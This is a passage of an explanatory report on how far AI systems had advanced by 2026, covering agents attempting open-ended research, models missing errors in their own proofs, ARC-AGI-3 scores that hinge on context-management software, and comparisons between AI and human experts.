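Research becomes much harder to automate when nobody has supplied a precise question and a way to check the answer. Kirgis and colleagues (2026), in *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, gave agents research questions from unpublished work for NeurIPS, a leading AI conference. Because the work was unpublished, the agents could not have memorised its conclusions. Agents running Claude Opus 4.8 did all the engineering, but the original authors rejected both of the resulting projects. A further run with GPT-5.6 Sol gave similar results on one of them.

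Two projects are too few to estimate a failure rate, and companies have since released stronger models. The authors also had their own ideas about how to answer the questions, which may have influenced their judgement. But the result fits the other evidence that carrying out a plan is easier to automate than deciding whether its results are worth anything.

AI systems are also poor at finding their own mistakes. *Notes on Generative AI for Mathematical Research* describes an attempt to prove a conjecture with GPT-6 Pro. After OSVerify found a major error, the model repaired the proof, and three further reviews by OpenAI's systems found nothing wrong. OSVerify then found another error that invalidated the proof. Since OSVerify also runs on leading models, it seems the three reviews missed the error partly because of how they were organised.

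The games in ARC-AGI-3 test how well a system adapts to something new. They come without instructions, so the player must discover both the rules and the goal. People can solve all of the games, but when the ARC Prize Foundation released the test in March 2026, the best AI scored 0.5 per cent. In September the foundation tested GPT-6 Astra, which scored 62.7 per cent with the standard supporting software and 99.9 per cent with software that used OpenAI's own features for managing the model's context, the text it can take into account at one time.

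Published data rarely come this close to isolating a cause. The model was the same, so much of the gap probably reflects how well the software managed its working memory. The gap shows how much an AI's apparent intelligence can depend on a part of the system other than the model. The higher score shows what Astra can do with the right support, but the lower one is a fairer comparison with other models.

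A released model's weights normally stay fixed, so even good software for managing memory doesn't let it keep learning. A mathematician who spends a year on a problem gains skills she can use on the next one, but the model can carry forward only its notes. OpenAI partly avoided this limitation in its work on Navier–Stokes by passing written ideas between groups and switching to a model that had been trained further, but both steps depended on people.

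### Which human standards they have passed

AI systems now exceed every individual person in some fields. No mathematician has ever produced correct results in as many specialities as the October manuscripts cover, even if many of the manuscripts turn out to be wrong. The systems also exceed individual experts in some kinds of persuasion and in many well-defined programming tasks. But they are still weaker than a capable person at learning on the job and at judging open-ended work.

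Mathematics offers the closest comparison between AI systems and large groups of people. Tens of thousands of research mathematicians had decades to solve the problems that OpenAI's model is claimed to have settled. But they never worked on any of these problems as a single, well-coordinated team, and Genewein and colleagues define superintelligence by comparison with such teams. Nobody knows whether one would have found the Navier–Stokes proof within ten years. Even if it would have failed, the definition requires a system to outperform large groups of experts at virtually everything people do, and the evidence for 2026 covers only a small part of that.
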